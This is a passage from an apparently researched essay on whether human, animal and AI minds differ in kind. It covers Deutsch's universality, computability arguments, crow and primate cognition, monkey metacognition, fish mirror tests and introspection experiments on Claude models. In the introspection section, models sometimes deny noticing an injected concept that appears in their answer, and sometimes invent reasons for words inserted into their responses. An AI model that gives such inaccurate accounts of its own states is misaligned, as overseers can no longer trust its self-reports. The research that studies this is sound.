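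*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. A home computer from the 1980s and a modern data centre are both universal, apart from their limited memory, but nobody would call them equally capable. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, doubts that AI can make genuine scientific discoveries, but he accepts that computers working on well-defined problems can find things that humans cannot for lack of endurance, speed or calculating power.

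A machine that uses the same method as a person but works faster differs only in degree, even if the machine finishes the job and the person doesn't. A thousand people might close the gap by dividing up the work, or one person might do it by living longer. With a better method, the gap can widen as the task grows. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list may have to check every entry. Someone who keeps the list in alphabetical order can halve it repeatedly, and needs about 20 checks for a million entries and 30 for a billion. No fixed increase in speed will let the first person keep up as the lists get longer. This resembles Alexander's rankings of running times, where no amount of the lower kind adds up to the higher.

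Two universal minds can differ by more than any fixed multiple of speed. But a mind that searches more slowly because it doesn't use an alphabetical list can learn to use one in a few minutes. Such a gap lasts only while one side doesn't know the better method or finds it too complicated to learn.

Some ideas may be too complicated to fit in working memory, the small store that holds whatever we are thinking about. DragonGod concedes that no human can fully grasp such an idea, but argues that we can get round this with pen and paper. A reader of *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* replies that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together, and cites the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Similarly, a child in kindergarten could learn logic's rules for manipulating symbols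 without knowing what they have to do with computer chips.

People get round the limits of working memory by summarising. A mathematician proves a result once, gives it a name, and afterwards thinks of it as a single item. If every explanation breaks into pieces small enough to hold in mind, and we can summarise each piece for use in the next, a small working memory only slows us down. If some explanations can't be broken up this way, a mind with a larger working memory could understand things that we could only check line by line. That would be a difference in kind in what the two minds can understand, though perhaps not in what they can build or verify. Nobody has shown whether such explanations exist.

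Deutsch can always reply that people could overcome a limit by adding hardware to their brains. But he told Patel that an ape could in principle be given a fully human intellect too, through intricate changes to its neurons. If we count what a mind could do after any alteration, apes and humans have the same range and there is no threshold between them. If we count only what a mind can do unaltered, humans may have limits too. Deutsch's best reply is that people can improve themselves, while an ape needs someone else to operate on it. This difference supports his conclusion only if people could make every improvement they might need without help from something more intelligent.

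This view also raises the question of which humans have crossed the threshold. Another commenter asks DragonGod whether someone with an IQ of 70 is universal, or 80, or 90. If people don't become universal at a particular point, then universality comes in degrees, and some mind might have more of it than any human. Deutsch holds that everyone is universal except people with serious brain damage. When Patel pointed out that over a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest level of a literacy survey, Deutsch attributed this to what they had learned and wanted to learn. Patel then raised the similar IQ scores of identical twins brought up apart, and Deutsch suggested that the cause could be some unidentified feature of how adults treat children. He may be right, but he relies on an unknown cause here after faulting others for proposing limits they could not explain.

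### Bringsjord and Chalmers

Selmer Bringsjord reaches a different conclusion from Deutsch's. In his division of minds by computing power, M2 systems have the power of a Turing machine, and M3 systems can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

The best-known of these problems is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H answers, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". H would be wrong about D, so no program can always give the right answer.

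Bringsjord mainly argues that an M2 system can never create an M3 system. If a Turing machine could work out a complete program for solving the halting problem, running that program would be an ordinary computation that solved a problem no ordinary computation can solve. Ordinary AI is M2, so a series of machines that starts with it will stay in M2 and never reach AI++, the level far above humans. He also argues that humans are M3 and AI is confined to M2, which would mean that AI can't even equal us.

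Chalmers makes two replies to each argument. First, as mentioned earlier, minds from mice to Einstein may all belong to M2, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that humans are anywhere near the top of it. Second, the mathematics rules out creation only when a machine has nothing to work with except its own calculations and digital input. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an M2 machine with robot arms could study them and build an M3 machine out of them, even though it is not made of them itself.

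Chalmers first answers the second argument by saying there is little reason to place humans in M3. Bringsjord has elsewhere relied on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, which implies that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Defenders of this approach say that a person can see that the statement is true, and so must be more than a set of rules. The usual answer is that we can see this only if we know the rules are consistent, and we have no such guarantee about the rules of our own thinking. Chalmers adds that even if humans are in M3, some natural process in us must be responsible, and engineers could use the same process in a machine.

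Selmer Bringsjord said in a podcast interview (Mind Matters, *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, 2022) that no known algorithm fully works for most of what we praise in human intelligence, such as creativity. But an undiscovered one may still exist. *Will AI Succeed?*, the "yes" half of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

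Some researchers who rank minds by computing power do not put humans at the top. Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, some of which surpass human intelligence. His title shows that he doubts we can reach those levels.

Chalmers's first reply also counts against Deutsch's view. If mice and Einstein belong to the same class of computers, the difference between them must come from better programs or more memory. Deutsch accepts this, since he attributes the human threshold to software. But mouse brains may then be universal computers too, so the universality of our brains cannot rule out a second threshold of the same kind above us.

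## Is human thought different in kind from animal thought?

Teilhard, Deutsch and Vinding disagree about what lies ahead of humans, but all three think a real break separates us from other animals. That break is easier to study than any future one because researchers can give humans and other animals the same tests.

Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, and most comparative psychologists still agreed when Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli published *Darwin's mistake* (2008). *Darwin's mistake* argued that the two differ in kind in nearly every area of thought, from social life to tool use, and largely for the same reason. The journal printed 24 replies with the article, several of them hostile.

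### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues accept that scrub-jays remember thousands of places where they have hidden food, and which other birds were watching at the time. Animals also respond to relations they can perceive, such as one object being bigger than another. But on this view, only humans can reason about relations between relations. A preschool child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest and a doghouse look nothing alike.

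To see the likeness, the child has to think about roles separately from whatever fills them. In "John loves Mary", John and Mary have different roles, and swapping them changes the meaning. People can also think about the role itself, which gives them categories such as "lover" and "tool", whose members need not share any visible feature. Penn and colleagues believe an ape recognises mothers and tools by their features alone. They think reasoning about roles is necessary for grammar and for explaining people's actions by their beliefs and events by unseen causes such as gravity. If they are right, this reasoning is a new mechanism, added to the abilities humans inherited from their ancestors.

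### The matching task

The standard test is relational matching, in which an animal sees a sample pair of objects and has to choose between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB, not CD. If the sample is EF, the correct choice is GH, not JJ. The correct pair shares no objects with the sample, so the animal seems to have to match sameness with sameness and difference with difference.

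Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass the test more easily by judging how varied the sample looks and picking the display that looks about as varied, without any concept of sameness. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for a set of identical icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 4 bits for sixteen different ones. An animal that relies on variety should easily tell 0 from 4 but have trouble telling 0 from 1.

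Joël Fagot and colleagues had already tested this. They taught two baboons and two people to match arrays of 16 icons, then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. The entropy had changed only in the second case, from 4 bits to 1. The experiment had only two baboons, but the pattern is hard to explain if they were using a concept of difference, since two different icons are as different as sixteen.

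A chimpanzee called Sarah, whose trainers had taught her to use plastic symbols, once seemed to have gone much further. In 1981, researchers reported that she could complete analogies between shapes, such as "large triangle is to small triangle as large crescent is to small crescent". A later study found that she was counting how many features changed. She treated changing a figure's colour and shape as equivalent to changing its size and filling, because each involved two changes, whereas a person would see them as different. She also appeared to recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody has repeated that result, and she already had a lot of experience with the objects.

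Evidence from monkeys counts against the variety explanation. In their reply, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus macaques that learned to tell a pair of identical items from a pair of different ones, so they could evidently distinguish 0 bits of variety from 1. The same macaques failed relational matching over thousands of trials, although chimpanzees pass it. If noticing variety were enough, the macaques should have passed too. Penn and colleagues answered that matching may take more processing than telling pairs apart. That is possible, but any failure could be explained this way unless we can say in advance how much processing each task takes.

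Edward Wasserman, who studies pigeons, complained that Penn and colleagues had rejected every existing test without saying what would count as success. They responded by proposing several experiments that need no language, and their article had already suggested one. In an existing experiment, chimpanzees watched a researcher hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model, then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. When the hiding places looked identical and the chimpanzees could only use position to tell them apart, two of seven did better than chance. But the four hiding places never moved, so those two may have separately learned which place in the model matched each place in the full-sized space. A chimpanzee that still found the soda when researchers moved the hiding places before every trial would be evidence against the thesis.

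### What crows did without training

Later experiments found evidence of relational matching in more species. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) tested five capuchins and reported the first evidence of this ability in a monkey from the Americas in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) reported the most striking result, from two hooded crows in Moscow, in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*.

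The researchers first taught the crows to match cards that looked alike in colour, shape or number of items. They then showed the crows cards with pairs of items for the first time. Each crow saw a sample card between two cups, each covered by another card, and uncovered one cup to look for mealworms. A screen kept the bird and the experimenter from seeing each other, so the experimenter could not give the answer away. Each session had 48 trials. On 36, the correct card looked like the sample, and the crow got food only for choosing it. On the other 12, the correct card matched the sample only in the relation between its two items, and the crow got food whichever card it chose, so these trials could not teach it the rule.

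The crows did eight sessions with pairs that differed in size, eight with shape and eight with colour. Guessing would give 50%.

| Relational trials correct | Crow 1 | Crow 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 72.9% | 76.0% |
| Shape | 74.0% | 77.1% |
| Colour | 61.5% | 71.9% |

In the first session of each kind, before the crows had much chance to learn, they chose correctly on 56 of 72 relational trials, or 78%. They could have picked up the rule from the other 36 trials, where the correct card matched the sample in both relation and appearance. But if they were learning it that way, we would expect their accuracy to rise over the eight sessions, and it did not rise significantly. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later reported in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that parrots also matched relations without training on the task.

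Penn and colleagues had argued that even a perfect score proves little, because a bird can still match 0 bits with 0 and 1 bit with 1, and these results do not refute that argument. The results do count against a narrower claim in the 2008 article, that no animal had shown any grasp of what sameness in one task has in common with sameness in another. The main evidence for that claim was that baboons, after learning to judge whether objects looked the same, needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge whether both belonged to the same category, such as food. The crows needed no extra training to go from matching single cards to matching the relations within pairs. Smirnova and colleagues think the earlier training gave the crows a broad concept of sameness, but warn that the birds may not process the pairs as humans do.

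The debate over hierarchy has followed much the same pattern. Penn and colleagues held that only humans reason about nested structures, such as a clause in the middle of a sentence. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, researchers trained two carrion crows to peck four brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as { ( ) }. Random pecking would succeed about 4% of the time, since four brackets can come in 24 orders. The crows then nested combinations of brackets that they had never seen together, on trials where any order earned food. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot have since argued that simple associations could produce the same sequences. In such debates, an animal passes a test of a supposedly human ability, and critics then find a simpler way to pass it. The critics are often right, but few of them have checked whether people also pass the test in the simpler way.

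### Macphail's hypothesis

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. He made an exception for humans because of language. An animal may fail a test because it sees the objects poorly, finds the response awkward or is not hungry enough, and Macphail held that researchers must rule out all such causes before attributing a failure to lower intelligence.

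Darwin thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human. If the opposing view is right, the lamprey and the ape are mentally equal, and the whole difference lies between the ape and the human.

*Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* shows how hard it is to decide such a question. In one test, the birds had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder by going round to an open end instead of pecking at the wall. Four crows succeeded on 73% of trials on average, and nine chickens on 23%. In the other test, the birds learned which of two options brought food, and then the researchers swapped them. The crows needed an average of 73 trials to learn the first rule, and the chickens 71. After the swap, the crows needed 122 and the chickens 87, but the difference was not significant with so few birds, and three chickens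 never finished. Someone could conclude that crows have better self-control but do not learn faster. Macphail would have asked whether the chickens were hungrier or had less experience of transparent surfaces.

Few researchers accept Macphail's hypothesis today, although Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf defended it in 2020. Its critics object that no experiment could refute it, because someone can always suggest another hidden reason why an animal failed. But Macphail's demand for controls has lasted, and nobody has found a measure that would directly prove him wrong. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that no behavioural test of general ability, comparable to IQ, works across species. Penn and colleagues partly agree with Macphail. They think pigeons, baboons and chimpanzees differ on the matching task mainly in how many icons they need to see and how much training they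 need.

### The same tests for children and apes

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet been to school or learned to read. Ten tasks were about the physical world and included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social and included learning a solution by watching someone and following someone's pointing gesture to find a reward.

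| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | about a third | about a third |

The children led by a wide margin on the social tasks but not at all on the physical ones, and chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to pull in a reward. If humans simply had more of one general ability, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give us access to everything else.

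The result is also awkward for Penn and colleagues, who expect the break to affect reasoning about the physical world as much as social life. They can reply that none of these physical tasks requires reasoning about roles, and that children of two and a half are only starting to do it. In their view, the gap is too large to deny by age five.

The social results may exaggerate the difference. In a reply to Penn and colleagues, R. Allen Gardner pointed out that Herrmann's experimenters were in full view of the children and apes they tested, and could have given hints without meaning to. Gardner, who had helped raise chimpanzees in homelike conditions, also objected to comparing caged apes with children from suburban homes. Even if the experimenters gave no hints, only the children were learning from their own species. A fairer test of an ape's social skill might use another ape as the teacher.

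If the scores are accurate, the children rank above the chimpanzees on average, since they are level on physical tasks and about 40 points ahead on social ones, but the size of their overall lead depends on the choice of tasks. They lead by about 20 points if the two kinds of task count equally, and by about 15 if every task counts equally, because there are more physical tasks. A researcher who had written fourteen physical tasks and two social ones would have found a lead of five points and might have concluded that children and chimpanzees are much alike.

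### General factors in mice and primates

A general factor like Spearman's might seem to solve this problem, if animals have one too. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues looked for one in mice. They gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way around, telling things apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. The tasks made different demands on the senses, movement and motivation, so good eyesight alone, for example, would not make a mouse do well at all of them. Mice that learned one task quickly still tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Mice that explored more also tended to score higher on this factor, so part of it may be temperament.

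In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still had to show, especially for primates, that the statistical factor is general intelligence.

This evidence makes humans look less unusual, because other species also have some individuals who are better learners all round. But, like Spearman's factor, it cannot place different species on a common scale. Children and chimpanzees could each have a general factor, with the best individuals in each group doing well at both physical and social tasks, and the children as a group could still lead only on the social ones. If children just had more of the same factor than chimpanzees, they would have led on the physical tasks too.

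### Accumulated culture

A child learns in a few years what other people took thousands of years to work out, so much of the difference between humans and apes may lie in what we learn from one another rather than in the individual mind. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagined a child who grew up alone on a desert island. They thought its cognitive skills as an adult "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

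Experiments with children support part of this. In the published replies, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie reported that three-year-olds choose at random in the relational matching task, but do far better if the experimenter calls the matching pairs by a word such as "double", or even a made-up word. In one study of five chimpanzees, the four that had learned to use symbols passed the task and the fifth failed. But three orangutans, a gorilla and some crows have passed without symbol training, so symbols seem helpful but not necessary.

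Language also affects how people think about space. Gentner and Christie described a study in which four species of great ape and German four-year-olds all remembered locations in relation to the surroundings. Older children and adults remembered locations the way their language describes them. Dutch speakers remembered them in relation to their own bodies, while speakers of a Namibian language that describes places by the landscape still used the surroundings. If we had tested only Dutch adults, we might have thought that humans and apes were born remembering locations differently.

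Penn and colleagues reply with cases of people who lost language or never had it. One man could not produce or understand sentences after brain damage, but he still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and beliefs. Deaf children whose parents do not sign have invented sign languages with a grammar. Neither case completely separates thought from culture. The man, for example, had decades of language before his injury. Gentner and Christie add that deaf children in Turkey who had invented their own signs did worse than hearing children at matching positions between two sets of shelves, apparently because they had no consistent signs for spatial relations.

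The strongest evidence against a purely cultural explanation comes from apes that grew up with people. Over several decades, researchers trained apes and other animals intensively in symbols. Some learned many signs and responded to their order, but none clearly mastered grammar. A child in the same surroundings learns grammar without lessons, so something about the child must be different.

That difference could still be modest. Gary Lupyan suggested that somewhat better memory, imitation and shared attention, all differences of degree, might be enough to let humans invent symbols and benefit from them, and that the symbols then make human thought qualitatively different. Drew Rendall and colleagues made a similar suggestion about association. They cited a program that learned which words have related meanings purely from the contexts in which they occur, and wondered whether a brain with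 enough associative power might come to reason about relations in the same way. Language models have since extended this approach much further, and they do solve analogies. But they learn from text by people who already reason about roles, so we cannot conclude from them that a brain could learn to reason this way without such help.

Penn and colleagues accept that humans need language and culture to fully develop their ability to reason about relations, but they insist that only humans are born with the potential for it. The remaining dispute is whether that potential comes from a new mechanism or from larger amounts of several old ones. This is difficult to settle because every adult human available for testing grew up with other people.

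### How a gap can open without a jump

Even Penn's critics mostly accept that there is a large gap between humans and every other living species, and the dispute is about its cause. But a gap between living species does not mean that evolution jumped. Thomas Suddendorf noted in his reply that only 40,000 years ago we shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia. The gap would have been much smaller then. If the great apes die out, our great-grandchildren will see a wider gap, although human minds will not have changed.

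Penn and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that "All similarities and differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree". They think there would be almost no break if every creature that ever lived were still alive. Teilhard, by contrast, claimed that reflection went "from zero to everything" between one individual and the next. Tests on living animals could not support his claim, because they can show what chimpanzees and humans do now but not how quickly the difference arose.

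Gordon Burghardt borrowed a useful distinction from the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who called a difference in kind superficial if a gradual change produces it and radical if it needs some entirely new ingredient. Water and ice differ in kind, since one flows and the other does not, but the difference is superficial because a steady fall in temperature produces it. Penn and colleagues disliked the word "superficial" because human brains differ from those of other animals in more than a single quantity such as size. They agreed, however, that ordinary evolution produced the difference without any new ingredient from outside biology.

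Humans and animals can still be compared. Penn and colleagues reached their conclusion by comparing how humans and animals had done in other researchers' experiments. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton replied that they knew of no test given to adult humans in exactly the same way as to animals, but fairer tests could fix that. If apes cannot reason about roles at all, then humans are still better at it. Where humans do not match or beat an animal at every task, the cause is some ordinary ability, such as the rats' skill at sorting examples or the chimpanzees' lead over young children with a stick. Those results would hold even if every human ability had developed gradually from something in an ape.

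## Does awareness of one's own thinking change what a system can do?

A crow that matches pairs of shapes may not be aware that it is doing so. Tests of roles and relations do not measure whether an animal is aware of its own thoughts, and anyone who thinks such awareness creates a different kind of intelligence has to show that it affects performance. Losing that awareness might matter a great deal morally even if the creature could still do every task as well as before.

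### Three kinds of self-awareness

Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as the way a toothache feels. Reflexive consciousness is knowing that one knows, and metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes, whether or not this feels like anything. A student who rereads a page because nothing has sunk in probably has all three, but they don't always occur together. A baby with a toothache presumably feels pain without reflecting on it. A program that asks for help whenever it estimates its chance of being right at below 60% is monitoring itself, probably without feeling anything.

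Metacognition shows up directly in test results, because a program that asks for help with questions it would probably get wrong makes fewer mistakes on the ones it answers. Reflexive consciousness shows up only through its effects, such as accurate reports of one's own reasoning, and a critic can always suggest that a simpler process produced those reports. If two systems gave the same answer to every question but only one had experiences, their test scores would be identical.

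Philosophers also speak of access consciousness, which is awareness of information that we can use in reasoning and in deciding what to do and say. *Evidence that monkeys have conscious awareness of self* (Bownds, 2021) describes experiments by Ben-Haim and colleagues in which this awareness reversed behaviour. If a flash on one side of a screen always means that a target will appear on the other side, people who notice the flash learn to look away from it, but a flash too brief to notice draws their eyes towards it. Rhesus monkeys did the same, so they seem to be aware of what they see, although a monkey can be aware of a flash without being aware of its own thoughts.

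### Whether intelligence needs experience

Many writers on AI treat consciousness and intelligence as independent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and adds that the definition leaves open whether that intellect is conscious. Chess programs fit this view because they beat every grandmaster and presumably feel nothing. So do mice, which may feel a good deal but can't play chess.

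In *Consciousness*, Vinding replies that "practically every field" includes ethics and the study of the mind. He argues that we can't judge whether relieving suffering should take priority over making happy people happier unless we know what suffering is like. A mind without experience would not know what "suffering" refers to. It also could not make the basic observations of a science of consciousness, because it would have no experiences to report.

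Vinding is right that a mind without experience could not contribute first-hand observations of it, but scientists often rely on other people's. A colour-blind researcher can study colour vision by questioning people who have it, and may discover things about it that they don't know. Vinding could answer that this researcher at least knows what seeing is like. But it is also hard to say how a lack of experience would show up in a test. A system trained on centuries of human writing about pain might write an essay on the moral importance of pain that philosophers rate above their own. We can measure how much worse the lack of experience makes the essay, if it does at all. If it makes the essay no worse, then whatever understanding the system lacks does not affect its performance.

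If the essay is worse, a machine without experience might be better than people at engineering and worse at ethics. Which of them ranked higher overall would then depend on how much weight each field was given.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think consciousness and intelligence are connected, but for a different reason. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects several views of new experiments on AI. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared "global workspace" where all of them can use it. On this theory, consciousness is a function, so it must affect ability, and a machine could have it. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three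 colleagues distinguish experience from this function and remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, found a way to ask monkeys about their memories without words. Each of two monkeys saw a picture on a screen, and the test was to pick it out from four pictures after a delay. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could take the test or decline it before the four pictures appeared. A right answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining always earned a less tasty food. On the remaining third, the monkey had to take the test.

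Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with one chance in four of being right. It will score 70% on the forced tests. If it declines at random, it will also score 70% on the tests it chooses to take, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will score 100%. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, as the delays grew longer, their accuracy fell and they declined more often, but when they could decline, they stayed accurate even after long delays.

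Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes an experiment by J. David Smith and colleagues in which two monkeys saw a series of images and then a single one. They could answer that it had been in the series, that it had not, or that they didn't know. Like people, the monkeys recognised the first and last images of a series most easily and tended to choose "don't know" for the ones in the middle.

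Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on whether the answers they had just given were right. A confident bet brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a cautious bet always brought a small reward. If the large reward were three times the small one, a confident bet would earn more on average than a cautious one whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. The monkeys bet confidently more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

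Critics suggest that the monkeys in such experiments simply learn which trials rarely earn food. A monkey that often goes without food after a long delay can learn to decline after long delays without consulting its memory, just as it could learn to decline when a red light comes on. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, addressed this by moving trained monkeys to a series of new conditions, where a rule learned from one cue would have worked poorly. The monkeys still declined when their memories were weak. Rhesus monkeys also tend to decline when researchers have shown them nothing to remember, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested whether monkeys could tell which of two images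 had come first in a list of five. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together, and they declined more of those tests.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that the monkeys respond to the state of their own memories but denies that they think about those memories. On his account, a monkey with a weak memory has only a weak inclination to take the test, so it chooses the certain food instead. This explanation is harder to rule out, because a monkey that thinks "I have forgotten" and a monkey with a weak inclination will press the same button. Hampton (2019) takes the middle position that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, but that only some of their metacognition comes from introspection.

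Neither reading supports the claim that reflection makes minds incomparable. If the monkeys know that they remember, Teilhard was wrong about animals. If Carruthers is right, they get the benefits of knowing when to decline without reflecting, so at least this improvement in performance doesn't require reflection.

Monkey species also rank differently on tests of metacognition and relational reasoning. Capuchins have had mixed results on metacognition tests that macaques pass, but they have succeeded at relational matching, which different macaques failed. The comparison is rough because the animals came from different laboratories and had different training, but it gives no sign that awareness of one's own memory comes with better reasoning about relations.

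### The mirror test

In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal touches the mark or tries to remove it. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* says that about 65% of human infants pass by 18 months, and that chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and some birds of the crow family have also been reported to pass. The paper added the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish, to the list.

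In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal doubted the result. A chimpanzee can touch a mark with its finger while watching itself, but a fish can only scrape its body against something, and it was hard to tell whether the fish were looking at themselves. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tested 14 new fish in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a brown mark there, and only when there was a mirror. Blue and green marks had no such effect, perhaps because they don't look like parasites, so a researcher who had used only blue marks would have concluded that the fish could not recognise themselves.

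In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) tested cleaner fish with photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even when it was on a stranger's body, but they still attacked a stranger's face on their own body. This is good evidence that they recognize their own faces.

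According to the "Big Bang" hypothesis, one of two compared in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), true self-awareness evolved once, in the common ancestor of the great apes. De Waal prefers a gradual view, in which self-awareness builds up in layers and the mirror test detects only one of them. If the fish results are sound, they are strong evidence against a single origin in apes. But they provide little evidence about reflexive consciousness either way, because a fish can recognize its own face without knowing that it has thoughts.

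### Inserting a concept into an AI model

Researchers can test AI models in an unusual way, by changing a model's internal activity directly and then asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, first reported in 2025, that did this with Claude models. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it prepared to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it was answering.

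He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Without the requirement on order, a model could start talking about bread and infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models wrongly reported one.

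The model usually didn't report weak injections, and very strong ones made it produce nonsense. At strengths in between, it sometimes denied noticing anything even though the injected concept appeared in its answer. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best. Among the others, success did not closely follow capability. Versions trained to refuse less sometimes did better than the released ones, but some of them often claimed to detect injections that had not happened.

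In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The model apparently used its earlier internal state, not only the text, to answer. This effect was strongest at a different depth in the network from the effect in the first experiment, so the two kinds of self-report probably use different mechanisms.

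### What the models are detecting

Several experiments in 2026 tested how much a model can detect about an injection it reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models. Both often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. One of them, a Qwen model, named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". If the model had detected which concept was injected, its wrong answers should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

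Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections specifically. They added trials without any injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had seemed to pass the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models still could not tell injections from prompts of this kind. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models from the original experiments.

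They also argue that accurate reports would not be enough. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activity rose above some level, and it would be right every time without representing the activity as the model's own. Carruthers makes a similar argument about monkeys. With an AI model, though, we can look inside. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a two-stage process in an open model. One group of internal features responds to injections of many kinds and turns off a second group that otherwise produces the answer "no". This process is more elaborate than a single threshold, but it may still detect injections without representing the altered activity as the model's own.

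Other researchers have given models something like Hampton's test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports causal evidence that models allowed to decline questions use an internal confidence signal to decide when to do so. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), most models could use such a signal to decide whether to delegate a question, but it predicted their choices only modestly, and often less well than outward signs of difficulty did.

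Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, examined the stated confidence of 20 leading models on six benchmarks. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence no longer predicted performance. The models' confidence seemed to reflect which questions are hard in general, but not which ones were hard for each model. Mathematics appeared to be an exception, but Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before stating their confidence, so they could base it on the attempt rather than on prior knowledge of their own abilities.

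### Thoughts that a model can use and report

The strongest evidence that some kind of awareness affects ability concerns access rather than reflection. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word later, even if it never does. They called the set of these patterns the J-space and tested the effects of changing it.

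When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8". The pattern for "spider" appears inside the model before it answers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, such replacements made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the wrong answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time.

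Automatic skills did not depend on the J-space in this way. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space at all, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

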